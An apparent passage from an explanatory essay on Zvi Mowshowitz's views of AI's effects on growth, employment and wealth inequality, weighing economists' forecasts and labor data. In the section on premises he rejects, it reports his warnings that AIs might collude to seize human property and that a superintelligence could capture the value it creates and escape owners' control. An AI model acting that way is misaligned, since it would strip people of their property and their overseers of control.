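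The same test applies to forecasts of very fast growth. Mowshowitz wrote in the same post that if you put cheap, copyable, human-level AI into standard economic models, "you get a ton of growth", which is also a conclusion that follows from its assumptions. He has been fairly consistent in applying this test. In *On Not Feeling the AGI*, he discussed GATE, an Epoch AI model in which AI adds around 30 percentage points to annual growth, and faulted it for leaving out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, much the same ones that Cowen emphasizes.

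He is less patient with people who accept AGI and still expect normal growth. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has said that AGI will blend into the existing 2% trend. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz said this was not "a defensible position", partly because he thought Karpathy was in effect denying the premise of AGI.

Mowshowitz does not expect every kind of AI to produce explosive growth. In *AI #57* he conceded that GPT-4-level models would not produce 10% annual growth, particularly with populations declining. If AI stopped improving near that level, he expected enough growth to feel like good times.

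### What "1.5 percent" meant

In the same post, Mowshowitz quoted a newspaper's account of a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise productivity growth "by 1.5 percent this decade". He wrote, in what sounds like a firm prediction, that it would be "'eat my hat' territory" if AI did only that.

Goldman Sachs had forecast about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which would make output per hour about 16% higher by the end. But the newspaper's wording could easily mean 1.5% in total, about a tenth as much. Mowshowitz never said which he meant, but he probably took it as a total. He repeated the phrase "this decade" a few lines later, called that much extra growth "the definition of baked in", and contrasted it with double-digit *annual* growth. Few people would call an extra 1.5 points every year baked in, since it would roughly double the usual pace of US productivity growth.

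Cowen's forecast of half a point a year comes to about 5% over a decade, which is well above 1.5% in total but well below 1.5 points a year. On the more likely reading, then, Mowshowitz would not have to eat his hat if Cowen proved right.

The best-known low estimate is from MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, or output per unit of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take over, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14.4%. He left out large gains from new scientific discoveries, which he didn't expect within the decade. *AI #57* came out shortly before the paper, so the hat remark is not a reply to it. But the remark's charge about assumptions still applies, because the estimate depends almost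 entirely on the 4.6% figure.

| Forecast | Extra growth per year, in percentage points | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (total factor productivity) | under 0.1 | 0.66% |
| Cowen (GDP) | 0.5 | about 5% |
| Goldman Sachs (output per hour) | about 1.5 | about 16% |
| GATE (GDP) | about 30 | about 13 times as large |

The forecasts measure different things and make different assumptions about AI, but differences in definitions couldn't explain a range this wide. Even Matthew Barnett, who is at the high end, said in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* that he was only 70 or 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would bring growth above 30%.

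People can also expect explosive growth without expecting it soon. Besiroglu left Epoch AI to start Mechanize with Ege Erdil, a company that aims to automate work. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with many of their views, including their belief that AGI is relatively far off.

### Weak links

The strongest current case for slow growth comes from Jones, whose model Patel had used against Cowen. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the weakest links limit total output. They fit the model to the history of US automation. Growth accelerates, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

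A roundup of skeptical arguments on the Effective Altruism Forum gives an example of a weak link. Suppose inventing something requires both summarizing papers and moving fluids between test tubes. AI may summarize every paper in seconds, but people still have to handle the test tubes before anyone can write the next paper.

One common assumption is that tasks substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of one half. In that case, if AI makes tasks that account for a share s of the economy infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises to 1 / (1 − s) times its old level. Perfecting 2% of the economy therefore adds only about 2% to output, while perfecting half doubles it and perfecting 90% multiplies it by ten. As s approaches 1, output grows without limit.

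This is a better argument than Cowen's list because it explains how AI could be superhuman at many things and still barely affect GDP. But fast enough automation would defeat it. If AI perfected half of all tasks over 15 years, the resulting doubling of output would by itself add nearly five points a year to growth, even with weak links. Jones and Tonetti get a much smaller number because they expect automation to proceed at roughly its historical pace.

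Mowshowitz's 2024 reply on cost disease answers only part of this argument. He can object that AGI would remove the weak links, which is true by definition if AGI can do every task, including the physical ones. But he would also need to show that AI will take over the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines did. His criticism of GATE suggests he knows that laws and habits could keep some links weak long after the technology is ready.

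### What productivity figures can show

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarizes a paper by Jones, concludes that AI's effects on growth may stay modest for a couple of decades. Economists will struggle to confirm or refute that from official statistics for some time, because the figures vary so much from quarter to quarter. US output per hour fell in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate. Between the same quarters, GDP went from shrinking slightly to growing at over 4%.

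Such swings can easily hide half a point. Suppose annual productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point around a known average. It would take about 16 years of data to distinguish Cowen's half point from chance with reasonable confidence. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points would stand out after about two years, although an ordinary boom could look the same. Acemoglu's estimate would be practically undetectable. Growth of 30% would be obvious within a quarter or two, and the 2025 figures are far below that.

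GDP also rises while companies build data centers, whether or not the AI they run turns out to be useful. If it is useful, GDP would miss some of the benefits. Conversable Economist suggests that AI tools could speed up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, but longer, healthier lives add far less to GDP than they are worth to the people who live them.

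## What he expects to happen to jobs and incomes

Mowshowitz expects mostly full employment if AI stays close to its present abilities. He thinks mass unemployment becomes a real danger once AI can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move into. He doesn't say when AI might reach that point or how high unemployment could rise, but in his roundups since January 2025 he explains what he thinks the outcome depends on.

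### While AI does only part of the work

His most specific numbers come from a hypothetical in *AI #100* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had said he would worry if AI made 30% of human labor obsolete but not the other 70%, because people would no longer all be in the same situation. Mowshowitz's instinct was the opposite. If AI did 30% of current tasks at no cost by 2030 and then stopped improving, he thought society would be vastly richer and people who lost their jobs could move to other tasks. He would expect "roughly full employment by 2035". In the meantime, he suggested generous temporary unemployment benefits and perhaps a four-day week.

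If everyone who did the automated 30% moved to the other 70%, those tasks would have about 43% more workers. To keep them all employed, customers would have to want 43% more of that work, or 14% more if everyone also switched to a four-day week. Much of the extra work would come from what might be called shadow jobs, which are worth doing but which no employer yet pays for. For example, a school might like to give every struggling pupil a tutor but can't afford to while potential tutors earn more in offices. In Mowshowitz's hypothetical, society has become rich enough to hire them.

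He dismissed the resulting changes in people's relative status with "so what?" That answer is easier to accept for the workforce as a whole than for an individual who loses out, such as a 55-year-old translator. Two weeks later, in *AI #102*, he was more careful. He called himself "a rather extreme optimist" about AI at its current level or somewhat beyond, but said that even this would be bumpy, with large downsides. He also thought AI would almost certainly go further, and could then take a person's current job, the job that would have replaced it, and the one after that.

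Low wages might not protect people's jobs at that point. Mowshowitz predicted that AI would soon do many jobs so much better than people that employers would use it even if they still had to pay the workers it replaced.

In the same roundup he considered whether investment in AI companies meant that either investors would lose their money or millions of jobs would disappear. He expected many millions of jobs to disappear eventually, but thought the companies would recover what they had already invested before unemployment became a major problem, and that they could also make money from entertainment, education and help with everyday tasks. He limited this forecast to existing investment, and said the scenario would be very different if the companies kept "adding another zero to the budget".

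In May 2025 Mowshowitz repeated an earlier argument in reply to Scott Lincicome, a defender of free trade, who had suggested that AI might create more jobs than it destroyed. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #117* that this was probably right while AI automated a limited number of tasks, but that trouble would come when AI could also do "the jobs and tasks you would transfer into". Most people would then have little to offer except work that customers value because a human does it. In April 2026 he doubted that either such work or supervising AI agents would employ enough people.

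He has reported other people's predicted dates without adopting them. In January 2025, Peter Wildeford, who had placed in the top 20 of a large annual forecasting contest three years running, said he was 50% sure technology would leave everyone unemployed within ten years. Mowshowitz came closest to giving a date of his own in November 2026, when he wrote in *AI #195* that AIs capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down, but that they also might not.

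Even if such AIs did arrive, physical jobs would last longer. A robot developer quoted in *AI #102* expected household robots to find their first real market by 2030 and to need another 5 to 15 years to spread. Mowshowitz thought this absurdly optimistic unless AI sped up the engineering, which he expected it to do. Office workers might therefore have some years to move into physical work, though they would compete with the people already doing it and push down their pay.

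### The labor market in 2026

Total employment in the United States has held up. Noah Smith wrote on Noahpinion in September 2026 that the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs was still near its all-time high. Tariffs and the Iran war should have reduced employment, so he found it hard to think of anything that could have raised it enough to hide large losses from AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had also found no material rise in US unemployment from AI. Amodei, his chief executive, had warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs to 2030, so the warning could still come true.

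Young workers have done worse. Economists at Stanford used records from ADP, a payroll company, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work AI could do. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *What is Really Going On With AI and Jobs?*, they found a relative fall in employment of about 13% for early-career workers in exposed occupations and nearly 20% for young software developers. Brookings notes in *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* that exposure made little difference to older workers.

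A fall of that size would barely show in total national employment. Suppose workers in their early twenties are 8% of the workforce and a third of them work in exposed occupations. Losing 13% of those jobs would reduce total employment by about 0.35%, even if nobody affected found other work.

Other data show a different pattern. In a study described by Brookings, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, and found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations. But the survey is much smaller than ADP's records and gives little detail on narrow age groups, so it could miss a problem that affects only the young. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so AI can't have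 started the decline.

The Roosevelt Institute reports a similar puzzle in *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened*. Since early 2022, unemployment has jumped more among the youngest people with advanced degrees than in any other group by age and education. The institute suggests several possible causes besides AI, including overhiring during the pandemic and, for new PhDs, federal hiring freezes and delayed research grants. AI may well be reducing the hiring of young people, but these studies can't show by how much.

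Some research finds that AI increases employment. *The AI Tidal Wave Doesn't Have to Drown Workers*, in Kellogg Insight, describes a study that measured firms' use of AI by how often their employees mentioned it on LinkedIn. Firms that used it more became more productive and expanded their workforces. Bryan Seegmiller, one of the researchers, gives an example from his own work of how AI can help a worker. It wrote the code for an economic model, which would have taken him several hours, and he spent that time on papers and on explaining his research.

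Mowshowitz had already questioned findings of this kind in *AI #100*, where he discussed work by Philippe Aghion, Simon Bunel and Xavier Jaravel. They found that firms using AI grew enough to raise employment even in accounting, telemarketing and secretarial work. He suspected that these firms were taking business from slower competitors. If a firm using AI grows from 100 workers to 120 while its rival shrinks from 100 to 70, a study of firms that adopt AI will show 20% growth, although the two firms together have lost 10 jobs. He gave no data to support this suspicion, and he still thought that AI would improve employment for now by opening up other jobs.

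He was more impressed by a study of accountants by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie. In *AI #117* he reported that AI let the accountants move 8.5% of their time from data entry to more valuable tasks, and that weekly client support rose by 55%. He took this to mean that clients were getting more help, not that each accountant was serving more of them. He thought the gain was so large because most jobs include a lot of routine work that has to be done first. If someone spends 30 hours a week on routine work and 10 on clients, using AI to cut the routine work by a fifth frees 6 hours, which is 60% more time for clients. Speeding up the client work itself by a fifth would add only 20%. Mowshowitz wrote that for now the accountant is needed to guide the AI and catch its mistakes, but that in time the AI will manage without one.

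Continued full employment is evidence against predictions that AI would have caused mass layoffs by now. It doesn't favor Mowshowitz or the economists he disputes, since both expect full employment while AI can do only part of the work. If AI became able to do nearly all jobs, including physical ones, and displaced workers still kept finding new work at good pay, that would be strong evidence against his view.

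### Inequality when machines do everything

Timothy Lee, who writes about technology and economics, argues that if there aren't enough jobs, governments can give people more money, and some of them will spend it on services from other people. Mowshowitz conceded in *AI #100* that there might then be some wage at which most people could find work, but saw no reason to expect it to exceed subsistence. If most people couldn't live on their wages, their standard of living would depend on who owns the machines.

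In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that ownership would become extremely concentrated. They begin with Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed labor. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. So as the rich accumulated capital, each additional unit earned less, while workers became more valuable and their wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between 20% and 40%.

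Robots that can do all the work would remove this correction, since each new robot would stay useful without another worker. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, who are already a much smaller group than people with jobs. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly in their own cheap homes, which would be of little use to an automated economy.

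Trammell and Patel say that if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests nine-tenths of the income and the other reinvests half. Their fortunes grow at 9% and 5% a year, so after a century the first is about 42 times as large as the second. Large investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to everyone else, and these companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel conclude that inequality will become extreme unless there is a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or the rich become far more generous than they have ever been.

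### The premises Mowshowitz rejects

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz agrees that the essay's conclusion follows from its premises ("Very, very obviously yes"). But he thinks the essay also relies on several unstated premises, including that people will still own most of the capital, control what happens to it, and have their property respected without limit. He expects none of these to hold.

He argues that if the law lets AIs own property, AIs that invest for themselves will earn the best returns and end up with nearly everything. If it doesn't, AIs will struggle to do business, and the property system may stop working. He also warns that AIs might eventually cooperate to seize human property while respecting one another's, and says that wealthy groups without power have often had their property seized. In *AI #165* he applied the same reasoning to the AI companies, writing that a superintelligence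 would by default capture the value it created, though a few companies or individuals might do so instead.

Trammell and Patel could reply that AIs would only manage the money, as investment advisers do now. Their essay does assume that AI advisers make all the investment decisions. This works as long as the AIs keep serving their clients, even when they are far more capable than the clients, who can't check their work. Whether they would depends on whether people can control AI, which economists can't settle with a theory of saving and returns.

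Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, also found the scenario implausible. He thought it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey human owners under 2025 property law, and he considered an uncontrollable AI more realistic. Mowshowitz quotes him as an ally, but Thompson also made the more hopeful point that he expected people's idea of property rights to change considerably if the world started moving toward such abundance. People might then share the wealth without anyone having to defeat its owners.

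### The economists' replies

Mowshowitz is more critical of Tyler Cowen and Brian Albrecht, who answered Trammell and Patel with standard economics. By his account, Cowen cited equations in which real wages could rise, and suggested paying for redistribution by taxing things rich people would keep buying, such as health care and homes in good locations. Mowshowitz said this treated the future as "ours in a trenchcoat". He asked why most spending would still be on human housing and medicine, and objected that such taxes would fall on people and spare AIs.

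He also admitted that Cowen was describing a nearer future in which AI had changed much less, and that the reply made more sense there. Cowen's taxes have a real advantage in that future because land with a sea view, unlike an investor's money, can't be moved abroad.

Albrecht asked how much less people would invest if governments taxed capital. Mowshowitz thought Albrecht had missed the point by discussing how easily capital replaces labor in a world where capital has already replaced all labor. But the question about investment remains, because a tax that slows the building of robots leaves less to share out. *Dos Capital* itself says that massive redistribution would mean "massive associated hits to growth".

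Mowshowitz had a stronger case against another of Albrecht's arguments, that capital's share could never reach 1 because machines wear out and their number would eventually stop growing. He dismissed it without explaining why, but a short calculation shows when it fails. If each $1 of machines produces $0.50 of output a year, owners reinvest 40% of output, and 10% of machines wear out each year, then new machines add 20% to the stock, wear removes 10%, and the stock grows by 10% a year. Ordinarily, output per machine falls as machines multiply, because there aren't enough workers to use them, and growth stops once new machines only replace old ones. If robots do all the work, a shortage of workers can't stop growth in this way. Albrecht's limit would still apply if land or energy ran short, though part of the income would then go to their owners.

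Albrecht said his reply answered only one small part of the essay. He said he had no good intuition for what would happen in a thousand years across galaxies, so it seemed reasonable to build from the basics. Mowshowitz does not expect the basics to hold, and isn't sure that even "wealth" and "consumption" would keep their present meanings.

### Supporting people who have no work

Mowshowitz objected to Garry Tan's view on the grounds that markets alone would not feed people without capital. But he thinks the remedy would be fairly easy if people kept control of AI. In *Dos Capital* he writes that a very small tax could give everyone alive unimaginable material wealth. If the economy were 100 times its present size and the population had not changed, 1% of output would pay every person today's average income. If the economy were only twice its present size, it would take 50%. His "very small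 tax" therefore depends on the very fast growth that Cowen doubts, and it would not be small if people lost their wages well before the economy had grown.

He is untroubled by the inequality that would remain. Patel had said it would be hard to justify some heirs owning galaxies even if everyone else had $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would happily accept that arrangement, provided he could enjoy the money in peace. He takes only one objection seriously, that great wealth turns into political power. A commenter argued that extreme inequality also destroys the social agreement that makes property rights enforceable, so nobody could count on enjoying the $10 million in peace.

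Mowshowitz expects massive redistribution if voters keep real control over capital. He doubts they would keep it, because they would have no way to insist on it once nobody needed their work or military service. Any support for people without capital would then be charity, from a government or private donors. He hopes for some, and notes that it would cost little compared with total wealth.

Trammell and Patel suggest several ways to limit the largest fortunes. Mowshowitz thinks inheritance taxes would raise little if AI had cured aging and the rich no longer died. He expects that forcing owners to spend a minimum amount would cause enormous waste. He supports taxing natural resources on Earth as a good source of revenue, but not as a cure for inequality. He thinks the most powerful governments could impose a large wealth tax across the planet if they wanted to, but that it would greatly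 reduce growth.

Mowshowitz fiercely opposes adopting a wealth tax now. When he wrote the post, Californians were considering a tax on billionaires that would cover unrealized gains, including stakes in startups at values assessed by the state. Under a 5% tax, a founder with shares valued at $2 billion and little cash would owe $100 million. He called the idea "grade-A stupid" and said it would destroy San Francisco as the capital of the technology industry. He thought letting people pay in shares would not prevent this, because they would still leave.

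The industry has made such threats before, and he admits that most were bluffs. High taxes on income and realized gains drive some people away, he says, but most stay if a place offers enough. He believes wealth taxes are different because the people affected leave and take their capital with them. He cites "historical examples" but names none, so his prediction rests largely on his own judgment. A prediction market gave the California tax a 19% chance of raising more than $1 billion. He thought 19% was probably too high, but that even 10% would be enough to discourage investment.
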